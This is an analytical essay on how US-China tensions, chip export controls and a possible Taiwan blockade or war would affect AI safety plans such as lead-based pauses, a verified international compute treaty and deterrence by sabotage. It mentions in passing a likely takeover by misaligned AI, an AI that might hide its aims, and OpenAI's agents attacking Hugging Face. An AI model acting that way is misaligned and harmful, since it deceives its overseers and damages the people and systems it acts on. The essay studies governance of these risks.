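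The pause uses up most of the lead but leaves some, because the AI systems will also need time to proceed carefully once the company hands the research over to them. According to the notes, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome of Plan C because a few months is so little time, and the plan fits a US government that wants to reduce the risk as far as it can without losing to China.

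The notes include one exception that is directly relevant to a Taiwan crisis. If China's progress comes mostly from stolen American models and methods, an American slowdown would barely reduce the American lead, because China would slow down too. American companies could then develop AI at the pace China would reach on its own.

### Export controls in late 2026

The United States both loosened and tightened its chip controls within a year. According to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, the Commerce Department issued rules on access to advanced computing on 16 November 2026, as part of an effort to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls through data centres abroad and rented remote compute. New rules also closed a route that let some Chinese chip designers have their chips made abroad without an individual export licence.

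TSMC responded by suspending some Chinese orders that it had previously been allowed to fill, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The suspension covers processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence. Those customers can generally still use older processes, such as 28 and 40 nanometres, subject to conditions on memory and packaging. TSMC has also begun to check more closely who owns its customers, who packages their chips and how shipments are routed. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also held back some chips for Chinese customers until licences came through.

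But on 19 November, the day Reuters reported the suspensions, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures showing that the Commerce Department had licensed the export to China of more than 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked for more than 3.4 million. Alibaba and Tencent were among the approved buyers. Nobody has established how many chips arrived, and Nvidia says it later stopped shipping its H200 to China. If every licensed chip had arrived, and each counted as one H100, America's advantage in compute would have fallen from about seven to one to about six to one.

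The licences came before the new rules, so the two don't legally conflict. But a plan that needs a two-year lead also needs Washington to keep its policy steady for two years, and Washington didn't keep it steady for one. Tightening the rules also strains relations with Beijing. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts thought the new curbs would test the truce between the two governments.

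The controls work mainly by steering Taiwan's output to some buyers and away from others, which would be impossible if a cut-off ended that output. Chinese companies could then add Western compute only by smuggling in old chips or renting chips already running in other countries, so the November rules on overseas data centres and remote access would matter more. The controls on chipmaking tools and spare parts would also matter more, because China's own factories would be its main source of new chips.

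### What each crisis does to a lead

A lead measured in time depends on how fast the follower moves. If the leader is G months of normal progress ahead and the follower moves at a fraction v of its normal speed, the follower needs G / v months to reach the leader's current position. With a six-month gap, that takes six months at normal speed and twelve at half speed.

Defenders of lead-based plans have a good answer to the worry about Taiwan, at least as far as hardware is concerned. A shortage of new chips would slow the followers too, since nearly all of them buy from TSMC, and the compute already installed would still be enough for a great deal of safety research.

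A short blockade of Taiwan would cut off new chips to all American companies for about nine months, so the order among them might change little at first. But the lead could pass from a company that rents its compute, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to one that owns its chips, such as Google. When exports resumed, the first customers to receive new chips would move ahead. If a company had paused during the blockade, its rivals might have used the time to secure those first deliveries.

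The compute ratio with China would hardly change, and measured in months the American lead would probably stay the same or lengthen slightly.

In the first year of a war over Taiwan, Huawei's output would add about 20 per cent to China's compute, far below the normal growth rate, while American compute would grow by about 8 per cent. Chinese developers would therefore slow down a lot, though less than American ones. The American lead, measured in months, could lengthen for a year or two even as the gap in capability began to close.

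The follower's speed depends on more than chips, and in a war Chinese companies would have more reason to copy or steal from American ones. The more China depended on copying, the closer it would be to the exception in the Plan C notes, where an American slowdown also slows China. But a single theft of the leader's newest model would wipe out most of the lead at once, however few chips either side had.

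**Breakdown of talks.** The American lead would barely change, because research doesn't depend on meetings between officials. Washington might even tighten its controls with no truce to protect. The harm would come later, because Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want to use the lead to reach an arrangement that China accepts, and Anthropic expects safety talks with Chinese experts to go best when the United States is far ahead. If Beijing had stopped answering, the United States would be in a strong position but unable to negotiate. Beijing would also have less reason to believe that an American pause was real.

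### A six-month lead in each case

A company that is six months ahead of its nearest rival might plan to use three of those months for safety work and keep three in reserve. At METR's 89-day doubling time, six months is about two doublings, so the company's AI can handle tasks roughly four times as long as the rival's can. During the three-month pause, the company would use all of its development compute for safety research. If that compute is 100 units, the plan provides 300 unit-months of safety work.

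The rival speeds in the table are guesses. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the slowdown would set in gradually, and in a long war speed would fall well below half.

| Case | Rival's speed | How long the pause can last | Compute the company must keep to get 300 unit-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | Normal | 3 months | All of it |
| Breakdown of talks | Normal | 3 months | All of it |
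| Short blockade | Three-quarters | 4 months | 75 per cent |
| War, first year | Half | 6 months | 50 per cent |

In each row the company gives up the same amount of its lead, three months of normal progress, which a slower rival takes longer to make up. In the war case this gives the company a six-month pause, enough to do twice the safety work it had planned if it kept all its chips, or as much as planned if it lost half of them. If it lost more than half, it could do less safety work than in peacetime, despite the longer pause.

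This result is surprisingly favourable, but it holds only if the rival doesn't steal the model and somebody allows the company to pause. Without permission there is no pause, so the last two columns don't matter. Kokotajlo's doubt also applies here. Six months is better than three, but far short of Plan B's one to three years.

### Would a government at war allow it?

A government at war would have strong reasons to refuse a pause. Its military would want the next model as soon as possible, and a company that proposed to stop for six months would look as if it were disarming. The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to slow a wartime project even when the original reason for it has gone. The United States started the project mainly out of fear of a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 American officials had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued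 at full speed. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience.

But commanders dislike weapons they can't rely on, and it would be very risky to put an AI that might be hiding its aims in charge of a network's defences. The US government could also order every American developer to slow down together, which no company can do. That would remove the domestic part of the race.

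The US government probably has the legal means to take over the AI companies. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* complained that it has no scenario in which this happens, although the Defense Production Act and earlier nationalisations offer precedents. The act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The reader thought that politicians competing for votes might take over the companies even without a war. A war would make a takeover much easier to justify.

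War would thus make Plan B easier to carry out but less likely to be chosen. Officials would have the power to secure a lead and use it for safety, but they would be least inclined to use it that way during a war. Plan C would fare worse, since it depends on a company's leaders being free to decide. If the United States stayed out of the war, both plans would have a better chance, because a chip shortage would slow everyone and the government would have less use for the newest model.

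A likely middle course is a slowdown that nobody chose for safety's sake. With few new chips arriving, a military that wanted AI quickly would take over installed chips to run existing models. That would slow training, but it would also leave fewer chips for safety research, so the country would lose most of the safety benefit of the delay.

### The lead condition in Anthropic's policy

Company safety programmes are the part of these plans that already exists. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best known. As Amodei described it at the CFR event, the company measures what its models could do in certain risk areas, such as helping an unskilled person make a biological weapon. When a model crosses a threshold, the company has to strengthen security and limits on use. The policy's safety levels are modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens.

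The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). As in other lead-based plans, the reasoning is that a pause by a company that isn't ahead lets others lead development and may not make anyone safer.

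A market fall could remove the condition for pausing. If Anthropic could no longer pay for the compute it rents, a richer rival might catch up, and the policy would then allow Anthropic to continue. A careful company would lose its reason to pause while under pressure to save money on testing.

If the government requisitioned its chips, Anthropic might still have the best model but too few chips to build on it, and whether that counted as a lead would be open to interpretation. If the government took over development outright, company policies would no longer have any effect. Secrecy would make a lead even harder to judge. Companies work out where their rivals stand mostly from the models those rivals release, and in a war the strongest models might never be public, so even an honest company could be well ahead without knowing it.

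The chip shortage itself has the opposite effect. If rivals are moving at half speed, a lead that looked marginal in peacetime may become significant, as long as the company measures it in months.

### Safety research that runs on spare chips

AI systems would do much of the safety work in Plans B, C and D. Copies of a model would look for faults in other models, run experiments and check one another's results under human supervision. Each copy needs chips, so the amount of safety work depends on how much compute the company is willing to devote to it.

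A market fall might help safety teams if chip supplies continued. If investors lost interest in AI while the factories kept running, companies would have more chips than their customers needed, and a safety team with a fixed budget could rent more of them. In a Taiwan crisis, the market would fall while chips were scarce, so the team could rent fewer with the same budget.

Requisition would hurt Plan C the most, because its pause needs nearly all of a company's development compute at once, and that compute is the obvious thing for a government to take. Plan D is less exposed. Even a company that had just lost a third of its chips would give up little by protecting a team that uses 2 per cent of them. Whether the team kept its share would depend on how much the managers cared about the work, as it does today.

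### Spending that investors finance

At the CFR event, Amodei also listed things that could stop AI progress. The first was an interruption in the supply of AI chips, for example through a military conflict over the "small, disputed territory" that makes them. The second was a stock market fall large enough to cut off the companies' funding, as investors' doubts about the technology become self-fulfilling. A war over Taiwan would interrupt the chip supply and cause such a fall at the same time.

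A pause is hard to finance even in good times. In 2022 Anthropic delayed the release of its first Claude model by roughly six months, partly to avoid setting off a race, and so gave up a chance to come out before ChatGPT. Amodei says the delay hurt the company commercially. This is one of the few cases of a leading company giving up lead time for caution, but Anthropic was then a young company with little revenue to lose. A company renting compute on the scale of 2026 would have to keep paying for it throughout a pause, and after a market fall it would be asking nervous investors for the money.

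Data centres under construction would add to the strain. In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, a one-year delay is more expensive for an American facility than a doubling of its electricity price. A cut-off would leave many owners waiting for chips, making loan payments with no computing to sell. Those who hadn't yet paid for the chips would lose less, since computing equipment makes up most of a data centre's cost.

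Requisition might solve the money problem. A government that took compute would presumably pay for it, and a company with a large defence contract could keep its staff and servers through a slump. But the company would then have to satisfy one customer, which might care about safety research only as a way to make the product reliable.

The research with the least commercial value would be the easiest to cut. Anthropic kept a team on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, for four years before the work showed any sign of making money. Amodei, the company's chief executive, cites this as proof that it can keep to its aims under fierce competition. This is reasonable evidence, though it comes from the company itself and dates from years when investors were eager to fund AI. No company has yet had to protect such a team while its funding was collapsing.

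## Plans that rely on an international agreement or a joint slowdown

A joint slowdown doesn't require any developer to be ahead of the others. If all developers slow down together, the pause can last years instead of months, but it depends on verifying that they all comply.

The time gained by a pause depends on which countries join it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but other countries did not, one of them would probably catch up within a couple of years. The paper therefore proposes a worldwide halt, led by Washington and Beijing, that could last decades. This is a detailed version of the halt that Barnett and Scher favour.

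*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained a draft moratorium on dangerous AI work, based partly on principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The 2025 draft also borrows from arms control and gives best-guess numbers for most of its limits.

### How the draft agreement works

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. The council would decide by consensus, so either government could block a decision. A technical body with its own director-general would do the daily work.

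**Compute limits.** The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, and smaller runs need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so some existing models used more compute than the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because better algorithms get more capability out of each operation.

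Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of chips, would update it every 90 days, and would give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

The number 16 comes from a calculation. At a realistic speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them need about 6 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years, to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters get there much faster:

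| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the banned level | How hard it is to find | Target date for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Fairly hard | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Hard | Year 2 |

Large data centres are easy to detect by their size, heat and power lines, but finding small ones requires sales records, interviews with technicians, and informers.

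**Checks on use.** Inspectors and cameras would watch the declared data centres, and the technical body could rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. If the body could not tell what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off. Chips that reliably report their own use would need fewer visits, but Scher and colleagues think the security features would take two to five years to develop.

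**Checks on production.** Monitoring would start in the factories that make memory and processors and continue through packaging and assembly. A factory that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly output to keep either country from stockpiling chips and then suddenly racing ahead.

**Research limits.** The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third a year, so a fixed compute limit would allow more capable models each year if research continued. The draft therefore bans work on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. It relies partly on few people doing this work, roughly 5,000 at the top AI companies, so inspectors could interview them.

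Under the draft, either government could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and inspectors would get in within 24 hours if both governments agreed. A country found in breach could face sanctions or lose its hardware. As a last resort, the draft allows other countries to use cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes to stop the forbidden work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to sign this agreement, and they suggest reaching it in stages. Washington and Beijing might begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. They could then set up secure lines between senior officials and warn each other of large training runs before negotiating limits.

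### Proposals to pace development

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the means to slow down AI systems' work on their own successors, in case that becomes necessary. It doesn't ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The signatories warn that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they turned to government because no company can slow down alone without falling behind.

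Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slower pace now. An extra year or two before models reach critical abilities, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, he wrote. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his three steps:

- Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
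- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help to be legal.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei adds that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools. His proposal therefore relies partly on keeping a lead over China, and its domestic steps don't need Beijing's consent.

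His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while encouraging rivals to adopt better practices, and that those practices fall far short of what safety requires.

Other proposals would replace the race with a joint project. A 2023 paper by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis describes a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to build the most advanced AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has suggested a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. American and Chinese staff would see the work from the inside, which would make the project easier to check, but each government would still have to watch for a secret rival project. If the partners fell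 out, the host country would keep the computers and perhaps the models. Scher and colleagues think a joint project is too dangerous for now because nobody knows how to align superintelligence, but they could accept a globally monitored one later.

### Where the two governments stand

*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary newsletter by Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". An editorial is not a diplomatic reply, but it suggests that Beijing would object to a slowdown that kept China behind.

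The MIRI draft would meet that objection better because it gives China a veto equal to America's and, as Scher and colleagues admit, gives up the American lead. Those terms would also make it harder for Washington to accept. Neither government has offered or formally rejected that version.

Both governments want to talk about AI risk. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop verification together, work that could continue if Beijing left the dialogue.

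### A short list of factories

A chip register is feasible because only a few factories make leading AI chips. Most AI processors come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants run. Inspectors at a handful of fabs, memory plants and packaging lines could count almost every leading AI chip as it was made. But a military planner could target the same sites, and a blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of the supply of these chips.

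Taiwan also has no obvious way to join an international agreement, because Beijing would not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

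But unlike the nuclear agency, the AI body would answer only to Washington and Beijing, at least at first. The draft also requires it to give both governments all the information it collects. Taiwan would have to admit Chinese inspectors, as under Plan A, and would have no vote on the council and no veto. It might agree under American pressure, but the arrangement would be harder than the nuclear precedent suggests.

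Moving chip production out of Taiwan would make the supply harder to destroy but not much harder to count, as long as the host countries accepted inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and even after years of rebuilding there would probably be only a few dozen advanced chip plants.

The larger danger to verification is a fab that a government builds for its armed forces or doesn't declare. Suppose China hid 1 per cent of the compute Huawei is expected to produce in 2026, or about 8,800 H100-equivalents. Together, they could complete a banned training run in about a day and a half. Spreading them over nine sites would make them much harder to find, and each site could still finish such a run in about two weeks. A run of that size might be harmless with today's methods, but it would matter more if secret algorithm research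 had also continued.

Without access to the factory, inspectors would have to rely on indirect evidence. Satellites can spot a large building with heavy power lines, but they can't show what it makes. ASML's sales records show who bought extreme ultraviolet machines, but SMIC makes Huawei's processors without them. Informers and interviews might expose a secret fab, because chipmaking needs many specialists and foreign suppliers. These methods would probably reveal a large programme within a few years, but could easily miss one the size of the example.

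### If talks break down

A suspension of official contact would hurt an agreement still under negotiation far more than one already in force, because negotiators have to meet and almost every stage Scher and colleagues suggest before the treaty needs officials from both governments. Judging by past suspensions, the delay would probably last from months to well over a year. Amodei's evaluators and the standards among companies in democracies could go ahead in the meantime, although American companies would be more reluctant to slow down without news from China.

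Once the agreement is in force, much of the checking doesn't need diplomats. But the draft requires both governments to act together in several places, and a government that simply stayed away could stop those parts:

| Part of the agreement | Who has to act | During a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and power readings at declared data centres | The technical body | Continues |
| Satellites and intelligence | Each government alone | Continues |
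| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | An American and a Chinese inspector on site | Stops if one side recalls its inspectors |
| Challenge inspections | Both governments | Stops |
| Tightening a limit | The director-general for 30 days, then both governments | Lapses after 30 days |

If Beijing recalled its inspectors over an arms sale to Taiwan, American companies could not legally carry out medium-sized training runs, and Washington would be tempted to let them go ahead anyway. The limits would also become outdated. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the ban, the same legal compute would be about four times as effective after a 15-month suspension.

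The draft could fix part of this by letting the council delegate powers to the technical body while keeping a veto. If the council delegated challenge inspections in advance, an absent government could block an inspection only by objecting openly to it. On-site approvals could work the same way, with a neutral inspector standing in after a set number of days. Beijing could still pull out of the whole agreement, but that would be a much bigger step than skipping meetings.

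### If there is a short blockade

In a blockade of Taiwan, the fabs would be on an island under pressure from China, one of the two governments that run the agreement. Taiwan would have strong reason to expel Chinese inspectors, and under the draft, a factory that nobody can monitor must stop making AI chips. If it kept making them, months of uncounted chips would pile up and leave all at once when the blockade ended. Cameras and sealed storage, or inspectors from countries outside the dispute, could prevent most of this if the agreement provided for them in advance.

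The clause on penalties could be more dangerous, because it allows a member to seize chips as a last resort if it has credible evidence of forbidden AI work. China could quarantine Taiwan and board ships to look for unregistered chips, claiming to enforce the agreement. Scher and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of abuse by forbidding the use of such actions as a pretext for taking territory, but Beijing already regards Taiwan as Chinese territory. The council would judge whether the action was justified, and China could veto a finding against itself. A safer draft would exclude seizures at sea and strikes on chip factories from the list of penalties, or require both governments to approve them.

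A short blockade would change little for data centres elsewhere, and inspectors could keep checking them as long as the two governments weren't fighting.

### If there is a war

None of the draft's fifteen articles covers a war between its members. Foreign inspectors couldn't stay in data centres that the host's armed forces were using. If they left, the rule on unverifiable chips would require both countries to switch those chips off, which no government would do during a war.

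Military secrecy would weaken the agreement even if the inspectors stayed. The draft already allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with less physical access for foreigners. This exception would cover a small share of the world's compute in peacetime, but in a war governments could extend it to most large data centres by declaring them military.

The withdrawal clause assumes an orderly exit. A member must give 12 months' notice and cite extraordinary events related to the subject of the agreement. During that time it must send its covered chips abroad or destroy them under supervision. A war over who governs Taiwan might not count as a related event, though the loss of Taiwan's fabs probably would. A country at war would ignore the clause and keep its chips.

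Some rules have held in wartime without inspectors. A 1925 treaty banned the use of poison gas in war, and although Britain and Germany both held large stocks of it in the Second World War, neither used it on the other's troops, largely out of fear of retaliation. That restraint depended on each army being able to tell when it had been gassed. A secret training run in an enemy's data centre leaves no such evidence, so fear of retaliation would do little to prevent it.

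If the United States stayed out of the war, the agreement might survive. The inspectors could stay, and the register would be easier to keep accurate because almost no new chips would be arriving. But Congress might refuse to share an AI council with a government that had just conquered Taiwan, even if the council was working.

### Does losing the fabs buy useful time?

People who want a slowdown sometimes find grim consolation in the idea that losing Taiwan's fabs would slow AI progress without a treaty and give safety researchers more time. Nobody serious proposes a war for this purpose, but the argument affects how much planners should worry about one.

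Shutting down chip production can slow AI development, and Scher and colleagues considered an agreement under which governments would close the chip factories and destroy existing chips. A country that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They preferred to keep the chips and monitor them, because existing AI is useful. A war would close most of the factories but leave existing chips running, with nobody monitoring them.

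Three years without new chips would delay AI progress by about 16 months. This rough estimate assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues do, that progress follows compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In a normal year the world's compute grows about 2.5-fold and efficiency threefold, so the product grows 7.5-fold. If compute stopped growing but efficiency kept its pace, the product would still grow threefold a year, which is 55 per cent of the normal rate measured in doublings. Three years at that rate would bring about 20 months of normal progress instead of 36.

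Efficiency would probably improve more slowly, since the threefold rate comes from years when compute was growing fast. If the rate fell to 1.3-fold a year, a three-year cut-off would allow only about five months of normal progress, a gain of about 31 months. Depending on the rate assumed, the cut-off would gain roughly the extra year or two that Amodei asks for, or more.

Safety researchers could also do a lot with existing chips. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. A pause could therefore be useful without new hardware, but only if researchers have access to the models and enough of the chips, and developers adopt what they find.

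In a war, governments might treat their best AI models as weapons and keep them secret. Few outsiders could then study the models, and the people inside would work mainly on what the armed forces needed. Secrecy might also slow the spread of dangerous methods. Scher and colleagues cite the 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default as a precedent for restricting AI research. But such a law would make a safety discovery as hard to share as a new weapon design. These concerns are strongest if the United States is fighting. If it stays out, companies may remain free to publish.

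Plans usually rely on an agreement to make a pause in AI development useful. After a war over Taiwan, the US and Chinese governments would probably be unable to negotiate one for at least the first year or two. Each would also expect the other to use any slowdown to catch up. The pause could still help if developers solved the main safety problems without an agreement, but that would be hard in a few years while they were short of chips and money.

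**Rebuilt supply.** New fabs would open in several countries, many with military funding and perhaps without inspectors. After the pause, a larger share of the world's chips would be outside any possible register, and China might have a larger share of the total than before. This is the most persuasive objection for anyone who favours an agreement, because this effect would outlast the others. The objection is weaker if the replacements are mostly commercial plants in Arizona, Korea and Japan, where governments could allow inspections once relations improved.

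**A jump when chips return.** Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the shortage, and developers could apply them at a much larger scale when new chips arrived. AI might then advance faster than if there had been no pause. But the conditions that would make the pause long would also make the jump smaller. If algorithms can't improve without more compute, the pause is long and the jump is small. If they can improve well without it, AI keeps getting better during the shortage, so there is less of a pause and the later advance is less surprising.

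The dangerous case lies between the two, where researchers use small machines to find ideas that reach their full value only on large ones. Scher and colleagues mention the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2 in a single step. A few discoveries like that during a shortage could produce a substantial jump in ability. The new fabs would open gradually, so the jump would probably take a year or more rather than weeks, unless governments had been stockpiling chips for one large project.

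### Could a crisis make agreement easier?

A more hopeful view is that a bad enough scare could make leaders willing to sign agreements they now reject. The best evidence is the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. Washington and Moscow signed it, along with the hotline agreement, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war in 1962 but never stopped exchanging messages, and both feared the weapons that the 1963 test ban covered. A blockade of Taiwan that ended in a settlement could create similar conditions for an agreement, particularly if leaders felt they had nearly lost control. A war would be a much worse starting point. Iraq admitted inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, but it had lost and had little choice. Neither the United States nor China is likely to lose a war over Taiwan so completely that it would have to accept inspections.

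A Taiwan crisis might also make leaders fear each other's navies and their own dependence on imported chips rather than AI, and they could respond by building fabs at home. An accident caused by AI would be a better argument for a slowdown. In 2026 the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, and the head of OpenAI agreed with him, but Trump still refused.

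If leaders decided during a blockade of Taiwan that they wanted an agreement, they might have only weeks to settle its terms, so they would need a workable plan prepared in advance. Because tamper-proof chip monitoring would still be years away, a first agreement would have to rely on human inspectors and on sealing or switching off data centres. Governments could arrange these measures quickly if they had practised at a few sites beforehand.

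## Plans that rely on threats of sabotage, and whether AI rivalry could bring on the war

Deterrence by sabotage needs less diplomacy than an international agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that its simplest forms require no new treaty, because each government can spy on its rival's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them without anyone's consent. So it looks like a natural fallback if Washington and Beijing stop talking. A war would undermine it much more than a breakdown in talks, because governments at war have reason to attack each other's data centres whatever happens in AI research.

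### From spying to strikes

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the United States and China would each threaten the other's most dangerous projects and leave ordinary commercial AI alone. The trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". They describe a series of steps that a worried government could take:

1. Its spies find out what the rival is building and how far along it is.
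2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data, the model or the chip factories, so that the finished AI disappoints its makers.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or a nearby power station.
4. The armed forces strike the data centre.
5. The government threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, and the dispute becomes a general confrontation.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the first three steps would usually be enough. They expect the arrangement to be fairly stable because frontier AI is easy to damage. It depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily bury them, and most AI companies have weak security. A government thinking of racing for dominance should expect to lose its project, so it has less reason to start one.

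A nuclear power deters by promising to hit back after an attack, while a government practising deterrence by sabotage would act first, before its rival's project succeeds.

The threat works only if governments know about each other's projects. It also requires signals clear enough to show the rival which activities are dangerous, and attacks limited enough not to start a war. To keep attacks limited, Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres far from cities. Barnett and Scher add that companies must protect their AI well enough to keep it from terrorists, but not so well that a rival government can no longer watch or sabotage the work. It would be hard to keep security within that range for years.

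### Would the threat deter anyone?

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, object that a government loses as much by halting its project in response to the threat as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well race and hope the project survives.

Some simple algebra shows how much depends on this. Suppose a racing government gains *V* if it succeeds. Rivals stop it with probability *q*, and being stopped costs it *L* on top of the lost project. Racing pays on average if

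(1 − q) × V > q × L

If a sabotaged government loses only its project, *L* is zero and racing is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of success. If rivals stop nine projects out of ten, *L* has to be at least a ninth of *V* to deter the government. When the prize is dominance over every rival, a ninth of it is still a very large loss, and the danger of a wider war is the most plausible source of a loss that size. Sabotage therefore deters less the more carefully governments limit it.

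Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government determined to race, because that government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research. They add that early, mild sabotage would show that rivals were serious, and that tying the threats to the riskiest methods could steer developers towards safer ones. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the plan would only slow a race, whereas the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests it would prevent one.

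Critics also doubt that either government would carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that the attacker would fear retaliation. They note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

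Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who did it. That is true of the damage, but Wildeford and Delaney argue that the victim might retaliate. Secrecy only helps the attacker if the victim can't guess who was responsible, and an American company whose best model failed for no clear reason at the height of the race would have few suspects.

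Hendrycks and Khoja cite American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme as a present-day comparison. When they wrote in September 2025, that use of force had stayed limited. Five months later, the United States and Israel began the war that closed the Strait of Hormuz. The war may have had other causes, but the example is now much less reassuring.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

The threat also needs a line that a rival shouldn't cross. Wildeford and Delaney think there isn't one, because AI improves in small steps and no single step resembles a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors with no human help. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft agreement, objects that a recursion could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months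 to years. They also argue that a vague line can still deter, since nobody has taken down the American power grid even though Washington has never said exactly which cyberattacks it would answer with force.

Jason Ross Arnold raises a harder problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model apparently surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could therefore miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a new commercial cloud service for an attempt to build superintelligence and sabotage it. If each side fears being hit first, both have a reason to strike early. Spying also makes the problem worse, because an agent who can check on a rival's progress can usually steal the research too.

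Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, even without their plan. They think inspections and regular talks would reduce the danger, but these would bring back some of the diplomacy that the simplest version of the plan avoids.

Mazarr would give up threats of sabotage. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers one country complete dominance. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely and keep up with each other's progress. Above all, he wants them to make data centres and the rest of society harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter AI-related conflict by making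 the AI industry more resilient.

The two approaches give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against strong defences because a rival might see them as preparation for a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which broadly favours deterrence, warns of a danger in combining the two approaches, because if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles.

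### If official contact stops

If talks broke down, the US and China could still sabotage each other's AI projects, because spies and hackers don't depend on diplomatic relations. Both countries would also keep receiving chips, so each would have as much to lose as before.

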